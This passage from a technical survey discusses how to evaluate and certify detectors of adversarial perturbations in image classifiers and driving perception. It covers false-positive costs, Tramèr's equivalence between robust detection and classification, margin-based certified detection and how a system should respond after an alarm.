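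7. Run the complete system, including any rule for combining frames, on hours of clean video in order. Give the false alarms per hour, the time per frame and the delay before an attack triggers an alarm.

The CIFAR-10 test in *Nowhere to Hide* used only 100 clean images, so one false alarm raises the measured false-positive rate from 0% to 1%.

A driving study already follows part of this procedure. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) tests its detector on the road datasets KITTI and Cityscapes and gives detection rates at 5% false positives for six perturbation strengths. It includes Gaussian noise as one of the perturbations, with these results:

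| Perturbation strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images flagged | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

At strength 1, the detector flags noisy images only slightly more often than clean ones, but at strength 8 it flags nearly all the noisy images. A 96% detection rate for an attack at strength 8 would therefore not show that the detector recognizes attacks. The study treats noise as something to detect, which makes sense if the noise also damages the output. If the output hardly changes, the noise results serve as a control.

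The effect on the output also matters when counting false positives. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inputs unlike the training data from inputs outside the "model scope", on which a particular network is not accurate enough. The paper studies systems that find the runway in camera images during landing, but the distinction fits small FGSM perturbations well because the perturbed images resemble the training data and lie outside the model scope.

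Some clean images also lie outside the model scope. If a detector flags a clean frame on which the steering is 15 degrees wrong, a test for attacks counts the flag as a false positive, even though the alarm was useful. Reporting the flag rate separately for clean frames with good and bad outputs avoids penalizing a detector for these useful alarms.

Another useful measure is the share of attacked images that change the network's output and escape detection. It equals the attack's success rate multiplied by one minus the detection rate among successful attacks. In the TERMon test, FGSM changed the class of 80.8% of the images and TERMon flagged 1.3% of those, so about 80% of the attacks changed the class undetected. With this measure, a fragile network with a good detector can be compared fairly with a robust network with a weaker detector.

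### Why one value of ε is not enough

EPS-AD detects perturbations with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds different amounts of noise to an image and uses the model to estimate, at each level, which change would make the noisy image more probable. It then averages these estimates and measures how far the result is from the averages for clean images. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was close to 1 at ε = 4/255 and hardly changed for ε above 2/255, up to 8/255, the largest value tested. Testing only at 4/255 would not show whether the detector does as well at 1/255 or 2/255, the perturbations people are least likely to notice.

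The best score can also depend on ε. The results of the two tests that Yun and colleagues combine often moved in opposite directions as ε grew, so evaluating them at a single ε could have made either look better.

Small perturbations should also have their own rows because the failures they cause are harder to explain. Redgrave and Czajka argue that people can recover from and learn from mistakes they can explain. At 8/255, an operator who looks at the image after a failure can usually see that someone altered it, but at 1/255 the failure looks like an inexplicable error by the network, and the operator may never suspect an attack.

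### Attackers who know the detector

Many published detectors have failed when the attacker knew how they worked. A detection rate measured on ordinary FGSM images is therefore an optimistic estimate of performance against a determined attacker. It is still useful for comparing scores and for finding those that fail even without such an attacker.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector at distance ε can be turned into a robust classifier at distance ε/2. This gives a way to check strong claims about detectors without running any attack.

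The proof uses a strict definition. A detector is robust on a clean image x if it accepts x and the classifier gives x the right class, and if every altered image within distance ε either triggers an alarm or still gets the right class. Now take an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If there is no alarm, output the predicted class.

2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that triggers no alarm, and output the class of that image.

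The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and triggers no alarm. If the search finds another image x′ instead, the triangle inequality implies that x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since x′ also triggers no alarm, the definition guarantees that its class is right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

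The search is far too slow to run, because it means finding an unflagged image among all the possible small changes to x̂. Tramèr argues that the result still matters. Researchers know of no way to gain robustness by spending more computation on each image, and there is growing evidence that a shortage of training data limits robust classifiers, whereas the construction needs no extra data.

Suppose a paper claims that its detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. If that is true, there is also a classifier, though perhaps a very slow one, that is robust on 90% of them at 4/255. The best robust classifiers at the time reached about 79% without additional data, so the detection claim deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have beaten that record by 11 points. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more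 robust than any known. Later tests completely broke many of those detectors.

The check applies only to claims about every possible change within ε. An AUROC of 99.9% on FGSM images measures detection of a single attack, so it doesn't imply robust classification or protection against other attacks. The definition also counts a false alarm on a clean image as a failure, so a detector can't qualify as robust by rejecting everything.

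The theorem is less discouraging at small ε, because robust detection at 2/255 implies robust classification only at 1/255, which is much weaker than robustness at 4/255.

The argument also applies to steering. Suppose every unflagged image within ε of a clean road image gives a steering angle within 3 degrees of the right one. Then the same search finds an angle that accurate for any altered image within ε/2 of a clean one.

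Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 gives a robust but slow detector at ε. This detector flags an image if the classifier assigns a different class to any image within ε/2 of it. It loses some accuracy on clean images because it flags those close to a class boundary.

### Certified detection from the margin

A detector can have a mathematical guarantee if its designer accepts enough false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a detector certified to flag every altered image that is within a stated distance of the clean original and has a different predicted class. The guarantee holds for any method of alteration. The distance is Euclidean, whereas ε in FGSM limits the change to each pixel.

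The detector relies on the margin q(x), the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. Suppose the network has Lipschitz constant L, so that a change of Euclidean size ‖δ‖ moves the vector of class scores by at most L‖δ‖. The difference between any two class scores can then change by at most √2 · L‖δ‖.

If an attack changes the class from "cat" to "dog", the cat score was at least q(x) above the dog score before the attack, and the dog score is at least q(x̂) above the cat score afterwards. The difference between the two scores has therefore moved by at least q(x) + q(x̂), which gives

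q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖ − q(x)

A small change thus can't produce a confident wrong answer. The detector has no access to the clean margin q(x), but that margin is never negative, so the detector can flag every image whose own margin is at most √2 · Lε, where ε is now the largest Euclidean change that the guarantee covers. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71.

The difficulty is that many clean images have small margins too, and as ε grows, the threshold rises past more and more of them. Zhang and colleagues tested the certified version on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1. For ordinary networks, provable limits on L are too loose to be useful. The detector then estimates L for each image from how much the margin changes when the detector itself perturbs the image. They tested this version on VGG16, a standard classifier:

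| Euclidean ε | FGSM step of the same size, in grey levels | False positives, SortNet, certified | False positives, VGG16, estimated L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | not tested | 15.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.5% | 29.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 31.5% | 75.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 58.5% | 93.6% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 95.0% | not tested |

*The second column divides ε by √3,072, for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image on the 0 to 1 scale.*

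Both versions caught all the attacks in these tests. But a budget of 0.1 corresponds to an FGSM step of less than half a grey level, which 8-bit rounding would erase. Covering a step of one grey level requires a budget of about 0.22, and covering two requires 0.43. At 0.43, the certified detector flags roughly half of all clean images. The same budget covers smaller steps in larger images. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, a budget of 1.0 corresponds to a step of about 0.7 grey levels.

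Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that limits the change to each pixel directly. It caught 99.5% of attacks at 1.5/255 with 80% false positives, and all attacks at 2/255 with 90.5% false positives.

The certified detector produces fewer false alarms than one that uses SortNet's own certified radius, the distance within which the prediction provably can't change. At ε = 0.3, its false alarm rate was 31.5%, compared with 59.0% for the other detector. The difference is puzzling because flagging every margin below √2 · Lε should be the same as flagging every certified radius below ε. It may come from the constants used to compute the radii rather than from an advantage of the certified detector.

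With an estimated L, the guarantee holds only for images where the estimate is high enough. On VGG16, the estimate was high enough for 62% to 80% of the successful attacks, depending on ε. The detector also flagged the other successful attacks, but the guarantee did not cover them. In tests against attackers who knew the detector, no attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier both changed the prediction and avoided detection. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% did both.

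These results are consistent with Tramèr's theorem. At ε = 0.5, the certified detector rejects 58.5% of clean images, so it can be robust on at most 41.5% of them. The implied guarantee for a classifier at ε = 0.25 therefore also covers at most 41.5% of clean images.

Improving the margins helps more than improving the test. After training VGG16 on attacked images, Zhang and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 7.6% at ε = 0.1 and 32.2% at 0.5, down from 29.9% and 93.6%. The version of the test in the table is also too slow for video at 30 frames a second, which allows 0.033 seconds per frame. On a data-centre graphics card, it takes about 0.15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.42 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. If L is known, the test adds almost no computation, because it uses only the scores that the network has already computed.

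### What the system does after an alarm

Dario and colleagues describe runtime monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, meant to trigger a countermeasure before a wrong output reaches the rest of the system. A detector's value therefore depends on that countermeasure. Zhang and colleagues suggest a safe stop for a self-driving car, human review for content moderation and a second identity check for face recognition. They argue that such systems can tolerate some needless refusals.

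A false-positive rate of 10% is easier to accept for face recognition than for driving. At a face-recognition gate, one visitor in ten would have to show a card. A car would get three false alarms a second, and an unnecessary stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash. Richter and Roy's robot had a milder fallback, which was to return to cautious driving and lose some speed.

The costs of the two kinds of error determine the best threshold. Let C_miss be the cost of missing an attacked frame and C_false the cost of a needless fallback. The expected cost per frame is

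π(1 − D) · C_miss + (1 − π)F · C_false

Lowering the threshold raises both D and F. It is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least

(1 − π) · C_false / (π · C_miss)

percentage points of detection. Take a detector with Gaussian scores of equal spread that catches 57.7% of attacks at 1% false positives, and again assume that one frame in 100,000 is attacked:

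| Cost of a miss relative to a needless fallback | Best false-positive rate | Detection rate there |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 29% |
| 10,000 times | 1.5% | 64% |
| 100,000 times | 10% | 90% |

A false-positive rate of 1% is a convention for comparing detectors and is not necessarily the right setting. If attacks were ten times rarer, a miss would have to be ten times as harmful to justify the same threshold.

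A weak score has no useful threshold. With the illustrative reconstruction error at 2 grey levels, each extra point of false positives adds only about one point of detection. Breaking even takes 100 points in the first row and 10 in the second, so in both rows the threshold with the lowest expected loss is so high that the alarm almost never sounds.

A system with several possible responses can set a different threshold for each. Saving the frame for later inspection has almost no downside, so it can happen at a low score. Slowing down should require a higher score, and stopping an even higher one, preferably over several frames. The system also needs a rule for ending the fallback, because a car that slows for ten seconds after each of 20 false alarms an hour drives slowly for more than three minutes of that hour.

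The fallback also has to work without the output that triggered the alarm. Slowing down gives a driver more time to react, but a car that keeps following the attacked steering angle will still leave the road. A second sensor, a map or the last trusted path could guide the car until it stops or a person takes over. If each alarm stops the car, an attacker could also stop it by setting off the alarm on purpose.
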